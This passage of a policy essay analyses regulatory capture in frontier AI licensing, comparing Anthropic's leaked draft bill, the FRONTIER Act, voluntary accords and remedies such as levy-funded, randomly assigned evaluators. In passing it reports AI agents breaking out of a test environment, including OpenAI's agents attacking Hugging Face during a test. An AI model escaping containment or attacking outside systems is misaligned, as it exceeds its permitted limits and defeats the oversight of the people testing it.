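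TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the size of the harm required, joking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) says AI-powered fraud would fall outside the test. Anthropic defends the numbers by saying it took them from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same ones. The test also concerns the harm a model could do, not the harm it has done, and a model that could help design a pandemic would easily pass $1 billion.

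The word "imminent" is the bigger obstacle. If a catastrophe would cost $50 billion and blocking the model would cost $1 billion, blocking is worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 2%. A judge who read "imminent" to mean "more likely than not" would wait until the chance exceeded 50%. The FRONTIER Act shares this weakness with Anthropic's draft, since it also requires an "imminent catastrophic risk".

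Anthropic's draft bill differs most from the FRONTIER Act in who decides, and when. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Commerce acts first and defends the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the text doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, since it would be the whole basis of the government's case, but the wording still favours the developer.

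Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the judge's role by comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. The comparison is partly fair, since American workplace inspectors need a court order to shut a dangerous site. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that a court can grant such an order without first notifying the employer. He also argues that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while losing control of an AI system might be irreversible.

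**The exclusion of other agencies.** US export controls stopped access to two of Anthropic's models on June 12, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Anthropic had lost nearly three weeks of sales and was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, so it had good reason to want one agency and one judge. But Cimino also said that the draft wouldn't replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. If he is right, the June episode could happen again, and the clause would protect Anthropic from an arbitrary administration less than the clause's defenders suppose.

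Charlie Bullock of LawAI offers the most charitable reading of the draft. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" and said its two main weaknesses, on emergency shutdowns and the agency's power to write rules, concern the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse. Concern about such abuse explains the judge and the single agency well, but is a weaker explanation for letting evaluators certify themselves, which Bullock expects would make them compete to offer the least bothersome audit. It doesn't explain why, by Hashim's account, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Eight states were already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

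The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim approves of its provisions on company security and automated AI research, and Bullock approves of its provision for evaluators to work continuously. Cimino says the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and would require a report whenever a model broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems. The attack on Hugging Face would have triggered such a report, though probably not a blocking order. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised changes. Cimino said the changes would give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

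### Voluntary commitments in place of law

An industry can also weaken rules by reducing the demand for them. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model companies that restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for legislation isn't worth the cost. For example, if a law would benefit the public by $100 million and a successful campaign costs $30 million, the public should campaign. But if companies voluntarily provide $75 million of the benefit, the law would add only $25 million, so nobody campaigns. The public is slightly better off with voluntary restraint ($75 million) than with the law ($70 million after the cost of the campaign), provided that the companies keep restraining themselves.

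The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026 by President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, fits the model. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", and no court can enforce it. It came less than three weeks after OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and Congress was debating several bills that month.

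A voluntary agreement can start at once, while a statute might have to wait for a new president. The agreement can also build habits and institutions that a later law makes compulsory. Amodei's November essay says the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's own use of embedded evaluators (Amodei). But InfoCom reports that he thinks one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Wei and colleagues cite the White House commitments of 2023 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for matching safeguards to capabilities, as examples of the agenda-setting that worried their experts.

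Whether the accord was meant to head off a law should become clearer in 2027. A company using it to delay legislation would tell the new Congress that the accord was working and should be given time. So far Amodei has done the reverse. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), an article on his essay, reports his warning that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves.

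### Protection from liability

Approval is most valuable to a developer if it also stops victims from suing. For a developer with a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment, immunity is worth $100 million a year, twice the illustrative $50 million cost of compliance. The rule could then raise the developer's profit even if it excluded no competitors.

In American courts, whether approval has this effect has depended on the statute's wording. After a Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery, the Supreme Court held in 2008 that he couldn't sue under state law over a device the FDA had approved, because the law on medical devices expressly overrides differing state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection sue the manufacturer of an FDA-approved drug. The law on prescription drugs has no comparable clause.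 A clause that overrides state requirements can therefore block people's claims for compensation even if it doesn't mention lawsuits.

This makes it awkward that Cimino cited federal rules for high-risk medical devices, the rules that defeated Riegel's claims, as an example of ordinary pre-emption. But he also says that Anthropic's draft preserves state common law on liability, which a device-style clause would remove. Amodei's November principles would also keep compliant companies liable. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", but Khan calls this a stance and not a standard because it doesn't settle whether compliance would count as evidence that a developer had taken enough care. A developer could argue in court that it had followed federal rules and published a federal evaluation, and might persuade a jury.

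None of the main 2026 proposals gives developers general protection from lawsuits. A weaker protection, where approval makes lawsuits harder to win, is more plausible and would be hard to avoid entirely under any licence.

### Which direction the evidence supports

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules than strict ones. They described several ways of weakening a rule: exempting a particular company, moving duties from model developers to the businesses that use the models, and replacing law with self-regulation. One expert said companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that it would cover fewer models.

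The experts' European example also shows that start-ups, as well as incumbents, can try to weaken rules. Cédric O, a former senior French official, helped found the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have spared it from duties under the AI Act. Start-ups may lack the influence to write a licence that excludes their rivals, but they can ask for an exemption, and legislators like to help them.

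State laws point the same way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Corrosive capture would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary caution about a new technology. Spending is more direct evidence. Meta put $65 million into a political effort in the 2026 midterms that thezvi describes as opposed to regulation, then withdrew $25 million. There is no known comparable campaign for a strict licence.

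Anthropic's October draft comes closest to meeting Carpenter's standard. The company wrote the text, and the FRONTIER Act provides a baseline, although that bill was also a compromise. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company long seen as promoting safety that was suddenly on the defensive. The draft still falls short of the standard because it never became law, so it can only be evidence of an attempt, and because Anthropic's fear of the administration is a credible alternative motive for some of the clauses.

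Six weeks later Amodei called for states to be "largely free to adopt stronger protections". In a post on X that Common Dreams reproduces, Bullock called the essay very good but said he expected Anthropic to keep opposing strong bills and would change his mind if it backed one. That is a fair test, and much better than guessing which document shows the company's real views.

The evidence therefore suggests that capture is more likely to weaken the rules, at least for now. But it is biased towards that finding. The interviews date from early 2024, when the leading developers had less valuable products to protect than they do now, and nobody has yet written the detailed standards that could quietly create a barrier to entry.

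### Who complains

The same proposal can draw complaints about both kinds of capture from different people. After Amodei's November essay, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduced a joke that he wanted to regulate his competition. On the day the essay appeared, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

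| | Entry-barring capture | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| Usual complainants | Start-up investors, open-weight developers, critics of regulation | Safety groups, state legislators |
| Typical complaint about AI rules | Approval and audits that only the leaders can afford | A ceiling on state law, or a power to block that officials can't use |
| The complainants' own interest | Often financial | Often a prior belief that the risks are large |
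| People affected who can't complain | Founders who gave up before starting | Victims of an accident that hasn't happened |

The reaction to the October draft came overwhelmingly from safety advocates, which suggests that its likely effect was to weaken the rules. Complaints are only a rough guide, because organised groups complain more than the people they represent. Nobody complains on behalf of companies that were never founded, so complaints probably understate the barriers to entry.

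### How one bill can do both

A single standard can be too weak for the leaders and too strict for everyone else. Suppose the leaders' most dangerous models need $200 million of safety work a year, while a newcomer's less advanced models need only $20 million. If the law requires every developer to spend $100 million, and the leaders already spend that much, they change nothing and the public gets half the safety work it needs from them. The newcomer must spend $80 million more than its models justify.

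One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because this would force competitors up to their level without requiring the large companies to spend more. The FRONTIER Act's tiers make this less likely, because small developers have lighter duties. But a newcomer that spends heavily before it has a dangerous model could still face the leaders' standard.

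Separate clauses can together have the same effect. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it crosses into the frontier tier. The blueprint also gives the evaluator no power to stop a release, so a newcomer could pay for a test that protects nobody. The amount it paid would depend on the threshold and on how costs are divided, both of which OpenAI left for Congress to decide.

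## Licence designs that make capture harder

Who pays for evaluations could determine whether a newcomer can afford to enter the market, and legislators make many such choices when they write a licensing law. Scholars have proposed remedies for most channels of capture, but nearly every remedy creates a new post, fund or list that a company could try to control.

### A seat for the public

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) argues that regulation often works best when the company and the regulator cooperate, because the company fixes problems without a fight and the regulator forgives small lapses. But cooperation also makes capture easier. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore give a public interest group access to everything the regulator knows, a seat in negotiations and the same right as the regulator to take violators to court. A company with something to hide would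 then have to win over the group as well as the officials.

For frontier models, the group would read unredacted test results and attend the meetings where a developer and the authority agree on safeguards. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted all the group's members to see the information, which would be reckless if it included working instructions for making a nerve agent. A few members with security clearance would have to read it on behalf of the rest, who couldn't easily check their work.

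The best evidence on consumer advocates comes from insurance. Daniel Schwarcz, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, examined programmes that appoint or pay them and argued that well-designed ones can limit the industry's influence. Since voters approved a ballot measure in 1988, California has paid groups to challenge insurers' proposed prices. Most of the money has gone to Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the measure.

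Ayres and Braithwaite propose making groups compete for the seat, so that a rival can replace one that has become too close to the industry. For AI, two seats would be better than one. A safety organisation would object to weak rules but might tolerate a rule that needlessly kept out careful newcomers. An association of businesses that buy AI would probably have the opposite bias.

### Checks inside the agency

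Carpenter and Moss think that many partly captured regulators are worth repairing. Their volume's suggestions include recruiting independent experts from varied backgrounds, appointing devil's advocates inside agencies, and extending White House review of new rules to cover an agency's failure to act. Devil's advocates are meant to counter the shared outlook that Kwak described. An AI authority could assign one team to argue against releasing each model and another to argue that a proposed requirement protects nobody. An agency could defeat the purpose by choosing advocates who never win. The evidence for the technique also comes mostly from experiments on small groups rather than studies of regulators.

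Reviewing an agency's inaction would help counter corrosive capture, because American courts rarely overrule an agency's decision not to enforce a law. But it would also give the White House another way to press for action against a developer it disliked.

### Evaluators whom the developer neither picks nor pays

Under a levy, each covered developer would pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue. The authority would pay evaluators a fixed fee from the fund, assign them at random and repeat some of their tests. Developers could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The experiment that cut false reports by Gujarat's pollution auditors used almost the same combination, so the evidence for this remedy is unusually direct. However, those auditors measured known pollutants, whereas evaluators of frontier models still disagree about what to measure.

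A levy can make a regulator dependent on the industry that pays it. Drug companies negotiate the terms of the FDA's fees every five years, before Congress renews them. Congress could avoid such negotiations by fixing the rate of an AI levy in the statute. Developers might still influence the list of approved evaluators, and drawing lots between two firms with ties to the same developer wouldn't produce an independent evaluator.

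Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure that would reward developers for giving outside evaluators more access. It counts the expert hours spent attacking a model and weights each hour by the evaluator's independence and access. Mehta's illustrative access weights run from 0.2 for someone using the model as a customer would to 1.0 for someone who can examine its parameters. If the developer's own staff have an independence weight of 0.3 and outsiders have 1.0, a thousand hours by staff with full access count as 300, and a thousand by outsiders with customer access count as 200. Giving the outsiders full access would raise their count to 1,000, so a developer that had to reach a set total would save money by doing so. The weak point is the independence weight, because developers and evaluators would all lobby whoever set it.

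### Jobs, meetings and reasons

A cooling-off rule for AI would stop testers from joining a developer whose models they had recently tested, which the bar on lobbying a former agency doesn't do. Emery and Faccio's finding that former officials stop helping to win contracts after about two years suggests how long the rule should last, although researchers would lose much of their expertise in two years away from frontier AI. The authority could make the rule easier to accept by paying testers while they wait. If 15 testers left each year and each received $195,000 for a year, this would cost about $2.9 million a year. Companies could still get round the rule by hiring through consultancies or persuading the authority to grant waivers, so the authority should have to publish each waiver.

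Requiring regulators or lobbyists to disclose their contacts can expose private lobbying. The Federal Communications Commission requires people who lobby it privately on many pending decisions to file a summary of what they said. After the 2008 financial crisis, American bank regulators published lists of their meetings on new rules. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec used these lists to show that banks and their representatives dominated the meetings on the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. The lists exposed the imbalance but didn't correct it, and they wouldn't include informal conversations, such as one at a dinner.

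Publishing the reasons for licensing decisions would make it harder for an authority to favour a company quietly, and would help newcomers learn what a successful application contains. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs*, compared 61 refusals with the companies' announcements. The press releases contained 14% of the statements in the agency's letters, and in 11 cases the company issued no release. Leaving AI developers to explain an authority's decisions could lead to similar omissions. The authority should also publish its reasons for approving a model or taking no action, since a captured regulator would favour companies through those decisions. Developers would press for redactions, as Anthropic did with METR's report, and some redactions would be justified.

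### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule that has come to protect incumbents or that no longer covers dangerous models. A review alone is much less effective. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons's *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years of a state removing an occupational licence, although many states regularly review their licensing boards.

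Automatic expiry is stronger, but a company that wants weaker rules can block renewal, and a politician can ask for favours in return for supporting it. Congress could reduce both dangers by letting particular clauses expire instead of the whole law. If the compute threshold lapsed, for example, the authority could set a new one from published evidence while the duty to report incidents continued.

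Mehta would have officials review the reporting requirements at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new dangers. Some of Mehta's measures also adjust automatically, because they rate a model's autonomy and reach against the most advanced systems. This would ease the requirements on followers as the frontier moved, even if their models could still help design a pathogen.

### More than one regulator

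A second evaluator reduces what a developer gains by silencing the first. In the earlier example, hiding a bad result was worth $200 million to a developer, so the evaluator needed a $50 million reward for honesty. If a second evaluator that the developer cannot influence has a 60% chance of finding the same problem, silencing the first is worth only $80 million on average, and a $20 million reward would be enough.

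Overlapping regulators make capture harder when firms can't choose between them, as banking shows. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The banks couldn't choose who came next, so they couldn't escape the stricter examiner. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, was able to switch regulators in 2007 by changing its charter. It moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the institutions it supervised and which Congress later abolished. An AI developer should therefore have to satisfy every regulator with authority over it, but each extra regulator adds to the costs that small developers find hardest to bear.

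### Rules for companies instead of models

The remedies so far would suit a licence for each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spent over $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year or plans to this year. Such a company might report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any of its models, so nobody would have to define when an update counts as a new model, and companies could not lobby over that definition. The rules could also cover failures unrelated to any particular model, such as poor protection of a secret training method.

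Ball and Ramakrishnan reject a trigger based on dangerous capabilities because it would give developers a reason not to look for them. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below a spending threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one. They have no good answer for the case where dangerous capabilities spread to many companies below the threshold.

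Rules based on a company's spending would help limit capture because spending is easier to check than training computation. But officials would supervise the same few companies for years, as bank examiners do, and might come to share the companies' view of problems. If the rules included a licence for the company, losing it would stop all of the company's work, so an official's threat to withdraw it would be more powerful than a threat to refuse a licence for one model.

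### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), proposes that governments license private regulators. Governments would set outcomes, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, and the regulators would compete to sell services that achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a regulator but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. The threat of losing their licence for missing the government's targets should discourage regulators from being lenient.

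In Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models, an expert group chosen by the government would license a testing firm only if the firm's work justified high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists produce certain toxins for biological weapons. Hadfield and Clark hope that a market for testing would attract investors and engineers whom a government couldn't attract. If it did, regulators would depend less on what developers chose to tell them.

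Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger of capture, citing the credit rating agencies and the FAA's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They expect private regulators to expose rivals that cheat, and suggest that a government might supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears in frontier AI, which has only about five leading developers. They also concede that a market for regulation may not be competitive where only two or three companies build a type of AI.

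Measuring outcomes is a bigger obstacle. If a private regulator of self-driving cars is careless, accident statistics will eventually show it. A careless tester of biological risks could have a perfect record until a catastrophe happened, and would meanwhile win customers by being cheaper. Regulatory markets therefore suit harms that are frequent enough to measure, which excludes most of the harms that motivate frontier licensing.

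### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes optional oversight. A government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer that opted in and passed yearly audits would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

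Ball argues against a single government regulator partly because doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens would lobby it. They might, for example, ask it to require that a licensed professional check every AI answer in their field. Critics who focus on Anthropic and OpenAI tend to overlook this kind of capture, although Stigler described butter producers using the state against margarine in the same way.

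To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in developers, keeping people with recent industry experience off their boards, and capping the proportion of staff with such experience. To discourage developers from choosing lax certifiers, the commission could revoke a lax certifier's licence, which would end legal protection for every developer it had certified. But officials would hesitate to expose Google and OpenAI to lawsuits at once, and a careful newcomer could lose its protection because of a model made by another of the certifier's clients.

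The protection is also worth more to large companies, because a company can't lose more than it owns. The immunity worth $100 million a year to a leading developer in the earlier example would be worth at most $2 million a year to a developer with $200 million in assets. Ball would consider limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than about $500 million in damage, which would preserve the leaders' incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

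### Liability without a gatekeeper

If liability were the only rule, no official could deny a newcomer permission to build a model, and there would be no licensing agency to capture. Companies would still lobby legislators, as American businesses did when they won limits on damages after an insurance crisis in the 1980s.

Ball thinks liability is a poor way to govern frontier AI development. Only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries, and courts award very different sums for similar harms. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's model. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had contributed little to the harm.

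Liability alone would burden the leading developers more than small ones, whereas critics fear that licensing would burden small developers more. Compulsory insurance would cover small developers that couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, but insurers would then help decide who could develop frontier models, much as a licensing authority would.

### Whether licensing is feasible

Neel Guha and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that licensing requires workable safety criteria and an agency able to apply them, both of which are hard to achieve for AI. They also warn that it could reduce competition. *Certified Safe* favours approval but lists similar difficulties, since officials would have to write specific requirements, find reliable experiments to test them and detect companies that use unapproved models internally. Ball doubts that Congress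 would provide enough money, because the agency that enforces chip export controls is underfunded and uses outdated computer systems despite bipartisan support.

These difficulties also make capture more likely, because vague standards favour the companies that officials already know.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) argues more broadly that no licence can keep capable models from spreading as training becomes cheaper. It argues that licensing would also concentrate the market, so that one flaw in a popular model would affect every product built on it. Kapoor and Narayanan favour strengthening the defences of the systems that attackers target instead.

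Licensing probably can't stop dangerous capabilities from spreading for long. Ball expects a capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10 million in two years. A licence could still delay the danger, which would help if governments used the time to improve their defences. This objection to licensing is weaker for loss of control, because the most advanced developer may have an accident before anyone else can build a similar model. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not after a dangerous model had spread.

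### Two licences compared

Suppose Congress considers two licences, both requiring approval before a developer releases any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the company-paid licence, developers hire their own evaluators, the law never expires, and it overrides state rules. Under the levy licence, the authority assigns evaluators at random and pays them from a levy, the threshold expires every three years, and states may set stricter rules.

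Suppose also that four leaders each have $50 billion in revenue and a newcomer has $500 million. Evaluation costs $100 million for each leader and $40 million for the newcomer, or $440 million in all. Under the levy licence, each developer pays about 0.22% of its revenue.

| Channel of capture | Company-paid licence | Levy licence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of evaluation | The newcomer pays $40 million, or 8% of its revenue | The newcomer pays $1.1 million; each leader pays about $110 million |
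| Evaluator's silence | A developer can drop a strict evaluator | A developer can't, but can still offer its staff jobs |
| Officials' familiarity with the leaders | The newcomer must find an evaluator whom officials trust | Officials get comparable tests of every developer, though the leaders have longer records |
| Standards based on the leaders' methods | Likely | Also likely, unless the authority has its own experts |
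| An ageing threshold | Cheaper computing brings ordinary start-ups under the licence | The authority can change it, and the leaders will lobby each time |
| A weak federal standard | It applies everywhere | States can exceed it |
| Staff hoping for jobs at developers | No protection | No protection without a cooling-off rule |
| Political threats | An official can threaten to refuse a model | The same, and an official who rigged the lot could also choose a hostile evaluator |

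The levy licence does most to reduce the newcomer's costs and the pressure on evaluators. It costs each leader only about $10 million a year more than hiring its own evaluator, so a leader that fought hard against the levy would probably be trying to keep control over its evaluator.

Letting states go further than the federal standard has mixed effects. Suppose the companies have a 50% chance of getting a weak federal standard, and three large states each have a 40% chance of correcting it. If the states decide independently, the chance that none of them corrects a weak standard is 22%, so the chance of weak rules everywhere falls from 50% to about 11%. But if each state also has a 5% chance of adopting a rule that shuts out newcomers, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. The same lobbyists would work in every state, so the real benefit would be smaller than in this invented example.

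Congress could limit the harm to newcomers by letting states add safety duties only for developers above the federal revenue thresholds. It would also have to keep politicians out of assigning evaluators, for example by requiring the authority to draw lots in public and publish its reason for replacing any evaluator.
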